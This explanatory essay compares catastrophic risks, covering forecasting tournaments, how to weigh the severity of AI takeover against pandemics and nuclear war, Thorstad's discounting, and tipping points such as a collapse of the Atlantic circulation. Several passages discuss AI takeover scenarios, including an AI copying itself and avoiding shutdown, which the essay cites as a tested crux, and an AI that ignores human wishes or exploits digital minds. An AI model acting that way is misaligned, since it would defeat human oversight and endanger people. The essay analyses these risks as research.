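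Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

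Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of forecasts about catastrophes, because predicting no change scores well every year until a catastrophe happens. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

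The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of each risk by 2100. The results therefore give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' ranking to the experts', or the reverse. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

### What the AI sceptics and the worried disagree about

Argument might settle the matter if track records can't. The 2023 adversarial collaboration tried this by giving AI sceptics and people worried about AI eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

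The worried group's median fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they moved so little. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%.

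They disagreed about what would happen next. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four main points:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond human ability at everything
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

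Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the pair of participants in the middle of the range, the answer should narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of it will probably outlast 2030.

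Different starting assumptions lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction would need very strong evidence. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents, and saw a cleverer species as a threat by default. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both starting points are reasonable summaries of history, and it is hard to see what evidence short of a catastrophe would show that either was the wrong choice.

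Both groups' figures cover only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. They are not quite probabilities of an AI takeover, because a takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not count.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some estimates do rest on a detailed calculation, and these can be extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

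P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The sound case contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

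A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw could be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

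Ord and colleagues also describe the safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before switching it on, physicists wanted to know whether it could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Part of the safety case was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignored an observation selection effect, since no one could have observed a world in which the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, so the collider was probably safe even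 though the original argument was flawed.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The paper's reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Another objection is that the paper's own argument could be wrong. Its reply is that this is possible, but even with a 90% chance of error, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

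The formula can greatly raise the 6-in-a-trillion figure for nuclear war. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the calculation misses something important, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100,000, about what the superforecasters think. The combined risk is about one in ten million a year, nearly 17,000 times the calculated figure. The method is awkward because both inputs are guesses. When a calculated risk is very small, the final answer depends almost entirely on how far someone trusts the calculation, so it is again a matter of judgement.

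Doubt lowers very high estimates in the same way. If an argument implies a 99.99% chance of doom, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk would then be 10%, the total is 91%. Estimates in the middle move less. If an argument implies a 10% risk from AI, but there is a 30% chance that it is flawed and the risk would then be 0.1%, the total is still about 7%. To get from Ord's 10% for AI to the sceptics' 0.12% this way, someone would have to think the argument is almost certainly wrong, which goes well beyond general doubt about arguments.

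### Are the published risks inflated?

Some critics do think that the published figures are much too high. The philosopher David Thorstad is one of them. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, describes the estimates that people use to argue for reducing existential risk as "pessimistically high". (The paper's main argument is about value, and it holds that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing risk.)

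One good reason to suspect that these probabilities are too high is that people who worry about a danger are the most likely to study it. Another comes from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, which questions Ord's claim to be roughly within a factor of three. It observes that where an estimate is already high, the true risk could be many times lower but cannot be a hundred times higher. Ord's 10% for AI is an example.

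Another reason comes from ranking itself. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 0.1%, and an estimator is equally likely to put each one ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is put at 1% and tops the list. The top estimate is then ten times too high, even though the estimator has no general bias. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It also tends to push the least understood dangers up the list. If estimates of a danger can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a true risk of 0.1% may be estimated at 10% and outrank a well-understood danger with a true risk of 1%.

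This is a serious problem for any list with AI at the top, because AI is the danger with the thinnest evidence. The right size for the correction depends on how big the errors are compared with the real differences between the dangers, and nobody knows either. The curse also doesn't mean that AI in particular is overestimated. The tournament's results are mild evidence of the opposite, since the forecasters with lower estimates of AI risk were more surprised by AI's progress than those with higher estimates.

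A more sweeping criticism is that such numbers are useless to governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but points out that governments still have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers, arguing that probabilities in risk management often come from experts' qualitative judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This seems to justify using judgement, but it doesn't make a judgement accurate enough to rank two dangers with similar probabilities.

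Some comparisons hold even if the estimates need a large correction. The sceptics' 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about ten times the ceiling of 1 in 8,700 a century for all natural extinction risks combined. AI therefore ranks above asteroids and volcanoes even on the low estimate, at least for extinction. Its place among the man-made dangers is much less certain. One of the sceptics wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. That may be true for deciding whether to act, but the ranking depends on which figure is used. If Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is right, AI ranks below them at 1% and well above them at 25%.

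## How should the severity of different catastrophes be compared?

Comparing AI with engineered pandemics by probability alone assumes that the two catastrophes would be about equally bad, an assumption Ord mostly makes. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a post about his book, quotes his rule that the importance of an existential risk is usually "the amount it contributes to total [existential] risk". Total existential risk is the probability of at least one existential catastrophe in a given period. On Ord's figures, removing the risk from AI is worth about three times as much as removing the risk from engineered pandemics, and about a hundred times as much as removing the risk from nuclear war.

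The argument for this simplification is that existential catastrophes differ far less from one another than from a good future. Pablo and Leo (2021), in an encyclopedia entry on total existential risk, say that a permanent collapse of civilisation may be somewhat better or somewhat worse than extinction, but that both are incalculably worse than a world where humanity has achieved its full potential. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 100. A collapse might score 1 if life is bearable and −1 if it is miserable. The losses relative to the best future are then 99 and 101, compared with 100 for extinction.

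The assumption can be somewhat wrong without changing the ranking. On Ord's figures, an engineered pandemic would have to be more than three times as bad as an AI catastrophe to rank above it, and nuclear war more than a hundred times as bad.

### Futures between worthless and ideal

Humanity could survive this century and still end up far below 100. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, depends on an assumption it calls Dichotomy, which is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or very good, and that nobody can steer it into the range between.

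Bostrom believes something like this because he thinks any civilisation that is good enough may keep improving until it is close to the best possible. The essay replies that an immortal dictator might want almost anything, and could learn what is morally best and not care. Another defence is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy people living in peace is already nearly as good as the world can get, most decent futures are close to the best possible. The essay rejects this defence too, partly because Dichotomy fails once we account for uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

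The essay also gives an example where preventing existential catastrophe is the wrong choice. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would also be permanently more authoritarian, making the whole future 5% worse. If a future without extinction or the world government scores 100, the expected score is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice. Pablo and Leo describe a similar problem with AI, which adds to existential risk but could also bring humanity closer to its potential. Judging AI only by its effect on total existential risk leaves out that benefit.

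Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the surviving future would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the average surviving future scores 10 out of 100, extinction loses 10 points and a permanent regime that scores 5 loses 5. The regime is then half as bad as extinction, although Ord's rule would treat them as equal. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that makes the same case as the essay, prefers a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave less than 10% of the value. Those arrangements would lose between 90% and 100% of the value, so treating them as equal in severity to extinction would be a good approximation.

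It is hard to know which view is right. But even a factor of two is smaller than the threefold error Ord allows for in each of his probability estimates. Middling futures are therefore a stronger objection to maxipok than to Ord's ranking of the standard catastrophes.

### Collapse, and a takeover that people survive

An unrecoverable collapse fits the equal-severity assumption well. A small population might farm for hundreds of thousands of years, which would have some value, but little compared with what an advanced civilisation could have done. It is hard to judge whether a collapse would be permanent, and the answer affects the probability of existential catastrophe more than its severity. If nuclear war had a 2% chance of causing a collapse, and survivors had a 5% chance of never rebuilding, the existential risk would be 0.1%.

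The severity of an AI takeover is harder to judge when people survive it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. For someone who values the whole future, this is almost as bad as extinction because humanity loses nearly all of its potential, but for the people kept alive it might be far better than dying. Christiano's definition of a takeover includes both this case and one that kills billions, so a single probability of takeover can cover outcomes that differ greatly in severity.

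### When the AI's own future has value

The outcome may also be less bad than extinction if the AI systems, or minds they create, have lives worth living. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include them. In *Discussion Thread*, the organisers of an online debate about existential risk deliberately counted digital minds as part of "we", on the grounds that most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where such minds matter morally and flourish.

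*Ethics of existential risk* gives one estimate that the universe's resources could support about 10^35 biological humans or 10^58 digital human minds. If digital lives count as much as biological ones, nearly all the possible value is in digital minds, and whether they live well matters more than whether humans are in charge.

On Ord's figures, AI would rank below engineered pandemics if a takeover left, on average, more than two-thirds of the future's value intact, because the expected loss from AI would then drop from 10% to less than about 3.3%. An even chance that the AI's future is as good as humanity's would not be enough, since it only halves the expected loss to 5%. To rank AI lower on these grounds, somebody would need to be fairly confident that AI systems would have experiences and that those experiences would be good. A takeover is poor evidence of this, because an AI that ignores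 human wishes may not care about anyone's well-being, including that of other AIs.

A flourishing AI civilisation might also fail to make up for the loss of humanity. *Ethics of existential risk* lists Ord's five reasons for caring about existential risk: the future, the present, the past, civilisation's virtues and humanity's cosmic significance. Happy digital minds could replace much of the future's value, but they would do nothing for the people killed in a takeover and might not carry on what earlier generations worked for.

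### Outcomes worse than extinction

Pablo and Leo say that the assumption of equal severity may not hold for "hellish" catastrophes, which destroy a good future and also create suffering on an astronomical scale. Researchers often call these dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. *A Critique of The Precipice* says that Ord's book does not appear to discuss them, and gives the example of an AI that exploits vast numbers of sentient digital beings to help achieve its goals.

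On a scale where the best future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a future as bad as the best one is good would score −100. The loss would be 200, twice the loss from extinction, which is not enough to change most rankings. But people who think suffering matters more than happiness may score such a future much lower, and then even a small probability of it can determine the ranking.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, a pandemic that ends humanity has a 3.3% chance, and extinction counts as a loss of 100 points. If the AI catastrophe is as bad as extinction, the pandemic ranks first, with an expected loss of 3.3 points, compared with 1 for AI. Now suppose one AI catastrophe in ten is thirty times as bad as extinction, a loss of 3,000 points. The expected loss from AI is then 0.9% × 100 + 0.1% × 3,000, or 3.9 points, and AI ranks first.

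Taking such outcomes seriously mainly moves AI and permanent tyranny up the list, since both could keep their victims alive, unlike an asteroid or a plague that killed everyone. A forum post, *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, argues that if very bad futures have a significant chance, making them less likely or less bad is very valuable, regardless of how likely extinction is compared with a good future. But it is hard to know whether the chance is significant. The tournament's questions were only about deaths, so its forecasts don't estimate that chance.

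### Counting only people now alive

For someone who counts only people now alive, extinction is the loss of about eight billion lives, and a disaster that kills a tenth of them is a tenth as bad. On this view, an AI takeover that leaves people living comfortably may be much less bad than a deadly plague.

This can change the order of AI and nuclear war, even on the tournament superforecasters' figures for 2100. Let x be the share of people who die, on average, in a catastrophe short of extinction. Subtracting the extinction figures from the catastrophe figures gives a rough expected share of people killed:

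Nuclear war: 3.93% × x + 0.07%

AI: 1.75% × x + 0.38%

If x is 10%, the lowest value the threshold allows, AI ranks first, at 0.56% compared with 0.47% for nuclear war. If x is 30%, nuclear war ranks first, at 1.25% compared with 0.91% for AI. The two are equal when x is about 14%. This assumes the same x for both dangers, which may well be wrong, but the comparison shows that AI's fivefold lead as a cause of extinction can disappear when the calculation leaves out future generations.

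Timing also matters more on this view. Most of today's adults will be dead by 2100, so a catastrophe in the 2090s would do them little or no harm. Slow dangers such as climate feedback therefore rank lower, while AI ranks higher for anyone who, like Christiano, thinks a takeover could happen within a few years.

The moral question is far from settled. Ord (2020), in *Appendix B*, compares the "Total View", which adds up everyone's well-being, with views that average it. He concludes that preventing extinction is imperative, even allowing for theories that give no weight to preventing it. This supports working on extinction risks, but it doesn't establish how much worse extinction is than a disaster from which people recover.

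### How much future does one rescue save?

Even someone who fully values future generations should ask how long humanity is likely to last. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect a short future, and so should place less value on preventing any one catastrophe.

The simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. It treats all existential catastrophes as extinction. The expected value of the future is:

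v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

If an intervention cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of the future after it. The gain is therefore (f × r) × (v/r), or f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century's value.

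Reducing a high risk looks even less valuable if the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives saved, which assumes that humanity could last a billion years. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which describes another of Thorstad's papers, points out that to lower the risk over that whole period by even one in a hundred million, the risk in each century would have to be nearly as low as one in a million. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, put this century's risk at 15–20% or more.

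Thorstad's discount is the same for every extinction risk, so it doesn't change their order, but it does change how they compare with disasters that humanity survives. If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 is repeated every century, surviving this one is worth six centuries. A nuclear war short of extinction that destroys a tenth of a century's value would then have the same expected loss as extinction if it were 60 times as likely. The superforecasters' figures make it about 54 times as likely, so the expected losses would be nearly equal. If humanity were sure to last a billion years after surviving this century, the war would have to be a hundred million times as likely as extinction to match its expected loss.

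Economists also discount the future for the risk of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, mentions that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change used a risk of 0.1% a year. That is nearly 10% a century, which in Thorstad's model makes the future worth fewer than ten centuries.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore a large value to reducing existential risk. One is to assume that centuries grow steadily more valuable, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Even then, cutting a 20% risk by 10% this century is worth only half as much as the current century. Another is to cut the risk by 10% in every future century, which is worth about the same, five-ninths of the current century's value.

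One assumption that does work is the "time of perils" hypothesis, in which today's danger is a short phase and later centuries are far safer. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
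| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly or so completely. One of the best arguments that it will is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that consumption creates the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Harris explains in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, that settling other planets would probably do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

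Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This is a large gap if AI is the main danger. Getting safely through AI's development might make later centuries safe, and surviving it would then be worth far more than it is in the simple model.

The time of perils hypothesis can also matter even if it is unlikely. In the most hopeful case in the table, cutting risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. Giving that case only a 1% chance adds 1.6 centuries to the value of the cut, sixteen times what the simple model gives. Thorstad's argument is therefore weaker against people who are unsure whether high risk will continue than against people who are confident it will.

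### The Lancet Commission's count of healthy years

The *Lancet* commission that ranked obesity above nuclear war in October 2026 used a measure that avoids most of these questions about the far future. The details here come from published accounts of its report by Dockrill and Anderson, and from the World Health Summit's description of the launch session, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

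Severity can be compared in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. The best and worst plausible courses of obesity from 2025 to 2100 differ by 23.1 billion DALYs, about 46 times the COVID-19 total. Low educational attainment and income inequality rank next.

Each of the 17 threats meets a threshold of a billion healthy years lost, but the accounts differ on which loss is counted. Anderson quotes Kanem as applying the threshold to the total loss forecast in the reference scenario, while Dockrill applies it to the avoidable loss. The figures can't be added up because the threats overlap. For example, the list includes both obesity and high blood pressure, and obesity often causes high blood pressure.

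The two threats that could cause extinction, nuclear war and malicious use of AI, are at the top of what the commission calls a pyramid of threats. The other 15, including climate change, natural pandemics and smoking, are on a level below. According to Anderson, the commission relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament because it had no history of extinctions to work from. The tournament's forecasts were for AI in general, so they may include takeovers as well as malicious use.

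A rough calculation shows why extinction can rank so low in healthy years. Suppose eight billion people would each lose 40 years of healthy life, or 320 billion years in all. With the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI, the expected loss is 1.3 billion years, and with the AI experts' 3% it is 9.6 billion. The chance would have to be about 7% to match obesity. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. At 10% the expected loss is 32 billion years, so AI would outrank obesity even without counting future generations.

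The measure captures harm that a list of existential risks leaves out. Obesity and poor schooling will not end civilisation, but they already shorten or damage billions of lives. Using one unit for disability and death also lets a health minister compare a slow, nearly certain loss with a sudden, unlikely one. For someone who cares mainly about people alive this century, the measure is a better guide than the probability of extinction.

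But it only measures health. An AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship that left people healthy but powerless would add nothing to the count. The measure also leaves out the healthy years lost when people are never born. Dockrill reports that better education lowers the projected burden partly by slowing population growth, so having fewer people counts as an improvement. This is reasonable for planning health services, but it makes the measure unsuitable for judging the loss of all future people.

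The cut-off at 2100 biases the comparison against slow dangers. It excludes a catastrophe in 2101 even if emissions in the 2030s made it unavoidable. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, interprets the commission as seeing a real risk of extinction from climate breakdown in later centuries. If that interpretation is right, climate change is in the lower level of the pyramid partly because of the cut-off.

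The commission also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which it judged too unlikely to matter this century. That judgment agrees with the survival record. It excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast interview with the commission's other co-chair, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard" that the commission nevertheless had to take into account. Excluding a danger because nobody can quantify it treats the risk as if it were known to be zero. Mirror life may deserve a low rank, but the lack of an estimate is not evidence that it does.

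## What makes a change abrupt and nonlinear, and can it be seen coming?

Mirror life is hard to rank because nobody has made it, and other dangers are because the harm may not grow in proportion to its cause. A lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for decades with little visible change, then fill with algae. Extrapolating from those decades would not have predicted the algae.

### A model with two stable states

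One short equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system (for example, the amount of algae in the lake), m is the outside pressure on it (the fertiliser), and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The term x is a feedback that pushes x away from zero, and −x³ limits how far it goes. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) uses equations of this type for lakes, ice sheets and ocean currents.

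The system can rest wherever the right-hand side is zero. When m = 0, that happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because x returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, and the slightest disturbance sends x toward −1 or 1.

Suppose the system starts at −1 and m rises slowly. At m = 0.3, x has risen to −0.79, and at m = 0.38 it has reached −0.63. As m rises, the hilltop moves down towards this stable state. The two meet at m = √(4/27), or about 0.385, and both vanish. The only stable state left is near 1.15, so x moves there. Raising m from 0 to 0.38 shifts x by less than 0.4, but raising it from 0.38 to 0.39 shifts x by about 1.8. The change is nonlinear because it is out of proportion to the last increase in m.

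Turning m back to 0.38 restores the old stable state, but x is now too far away to return to it. Even at m = 0, x falls only to 1. It returns to the lower state only once m falls below −0.385, so m has to drop by about 0.77 to undo an increase of 0.01. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis.

There may still be time to turn back just after the system crosses the threshold. At m = 0.4, x takes about 17 units of time to climb from −1 to 0, because hardly anything drives it at first. At m = 1, the same climb takes only about 1.4 units. If m returns to 0 before x reaches 0, the system goes back to −1. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes a similar window of opportunity in the climate, though its length is essentially unpredictable.

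### Push, shock and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip: a slow push past a threshold, random shocks, and change that is too fast.

A shock can push x over the hilltop while m is still below the threshold. This takes a shock larger than 1 at m = 0, but only 0.45 at m = 0.3 and 0.11 at m = 0.38. A shock will therefore probably tip a system under heavy pressure before the pressure reaches the threshold.

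Ashwin and colleagues use a different equation for tipping caused by speed, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ. Its stable state is at −λ − √μ, so if λ rises at a steady speed r, the stable state moves down at speed r. But x can never fall faster than μ, because a square is never negative. If r is greater than μ, x lags further and further behind the stable state, then runs away in the other direction. The system would be safe at any value of λ if λ got there slowly.

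The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) may behave like this. It carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. It partly sustains itself because the water it brings north is salty, which makes it dense enough to sink. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model at different rates. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still running after 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's rate of 2.6, it began to collapse at about 2°C.

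The model makes the circulation too stable, so the researchers compensated by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed when they added a large amount and recovered when they added less. The 2°C figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that speed matters.

Random shocks and the speed of change can also combine to tip a system. Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, found that noise can tip a system even when conditions change much more slowly than the rate that would tip it without noise. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) concludes that the Atlantic circulation has a zone in which the probability of tipping rises, with no fixed safe limit.

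### Slowing down before a threshold

When a slow push brings a system close to its threshold, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In the two-state model, a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 2 per unit of time at m = 0. The rate is 0.86 at m = 0.3 and only 0.19 at m = 0.38. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they look for it in regular measurements of the system. A simple description of those measurements is:

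next deviation = a × current deviation + a random shock

The number a is the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement. As a approaches 1, each value resembles the last more closely and the effects of past shocks accumulate. Let the shocks have variance s² and the deviations have variance V. Each step keeps a²V and adds s², so in a steady state V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²).

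| a | Variance | Share of a shock left after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 s² | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 s² | 59% |
| 0.99 | 50 s² | 95% |

Rising variance and a rising a are the standard early-warning signals. They are appealing because they require only a record of the system, not a theory of how it works. But both can rise without the system getting any closer to the threshold. Variance also rises if the shocks get bigger, and a also rises if the shocks become more alike from one measurement to the next.

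The signals also work only when a slow push causes the tipping. Tipping caused by shocks alone gives no such warning, and *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) calls it "fundamentally unpredictable". Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) note in *Early warning signals* that some systems slow down without then shifting suddenly.

### How well the warnings work

Early warning signals have worked well in the laboratory. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports tests on a thermoacoustic device, in which heat and sound can reinforce each other until the sound becomes a violent oscillation. The signals gave no false warnings in runs where the oscillation never developed, but the faster the experimenters changed the settings, the less warning they got.

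*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a full climate model, but detecting them took about 550 years of monitoring. Continuous direct measurements of the real Atlantic circulation began in 2004.

False alarms are a problem even under good conditions. In simulations described in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance signal sensitive enough to catch 90% of approaching transitions had a false-alarm rate of 49%. If 10 systems in 100 were approaching a threshold, the signal would catch 9 of them but also go off for about 44 of the other 90, so only about one alarm in six would be right. A less sensitive signal would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real transitions.

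*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a chance run of shocks can tip a system that was not moving towards a threshold, and produce the same rising pattern beforehand as if it were. Researchers can easily overlook this if they test a signal only on systems they know collapsed.

Honeybee colonies provide a test outside the laboratory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found the expected trends in hive temperatures, but they did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better guide. In simulations, the signals became statistically significant with 27 years of data, whereas mites and the virus associated with them can destroy a colony within a year or two.

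Warnings for the climate may also come too late. Lohmann shows that when pressure rises at a realistic speed, the slowing may become detectable only long after the threshold has been crossed. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several variables, the signals may appear only very close to the threshold. Even a correct warning doesn't show how large the change will be. In simulations, Greenland's ice sheet can collapse only in the north or only in the south, so the same signal could precede a partial or a total loss. Researchers need a detailed model of the ice sheet to tell these outcomes apart, although the signals were meant to work without one.

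### The dispute over a date for the Atlantic collapse

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation would tip. Because direct measurements began only recently, they used sea-surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. They found that variance and autocorrelation (the a above) had both risen, then fitted an equation with a threshold to the record and extended it forwards.

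Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen have revised their date range for an AMOC collapse twice. Their preprint gave a 95% interval of 2034–2128, and the journal version gave 2025–2095. Their *Author Correction* (2025) then fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimated date by eight years, and the interval is now 2037–2109. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used different data and estimated an average date of 2050, but it reports that some of the data come from models with their own biases.

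*Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026) contains the most damaging criticism. The Ditlevsens' equation has a threshold whatever numbers go into it, so their method assumes that a tipping point exists. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a cubic equation, which may or may not have a threshold. The cubic equation fitted the record at least as well and predicted a smooth weakening with no collapse. They then used it to generate 1,000 artificial records of a circulation that never tips. The original method predicted collapse dates for these records clustered around the middle of this century, and about three-quarters of the records passed the original test for rising variance and autocorrelation.

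The statistics and the data also have problems. The narrow interval depends on a penalty that the Ditlevsens placed on one of the equation's parameters. Without the penalty, and with improved code, Morr and colleagues get 2042–5108. Early ocean measurements were also sparse, and the method that filled the gaps smoothed out some of the natural variation, so part of the rise in variance reflects better coverage. Other temperature datasets give dates spread over thousands of years. Ben Yami (2024) had already concluded that the uncertainties were too large to predict a date, but Ben Yami is also one of Morr's co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

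In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, a scientist argues for taking the warning seriously because several approaches point the same way and people would want to rule out this risk with 99.9% certainty. That is a good reason for caution, but the agreement is weaker evidence when the studies all assume that a threshold exists. A study that looks for a physical cause is more persuasive. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) tracked how much fresh water the circulation moves across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping, without fitting a curve to past variance.

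By contrast, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found no complete collapse in any of 34 climate models, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going. According to MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, 61 experts who met in June 2026 disagreed about whether the circulation will tip. They broadly agreed that it will weaken and that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world.

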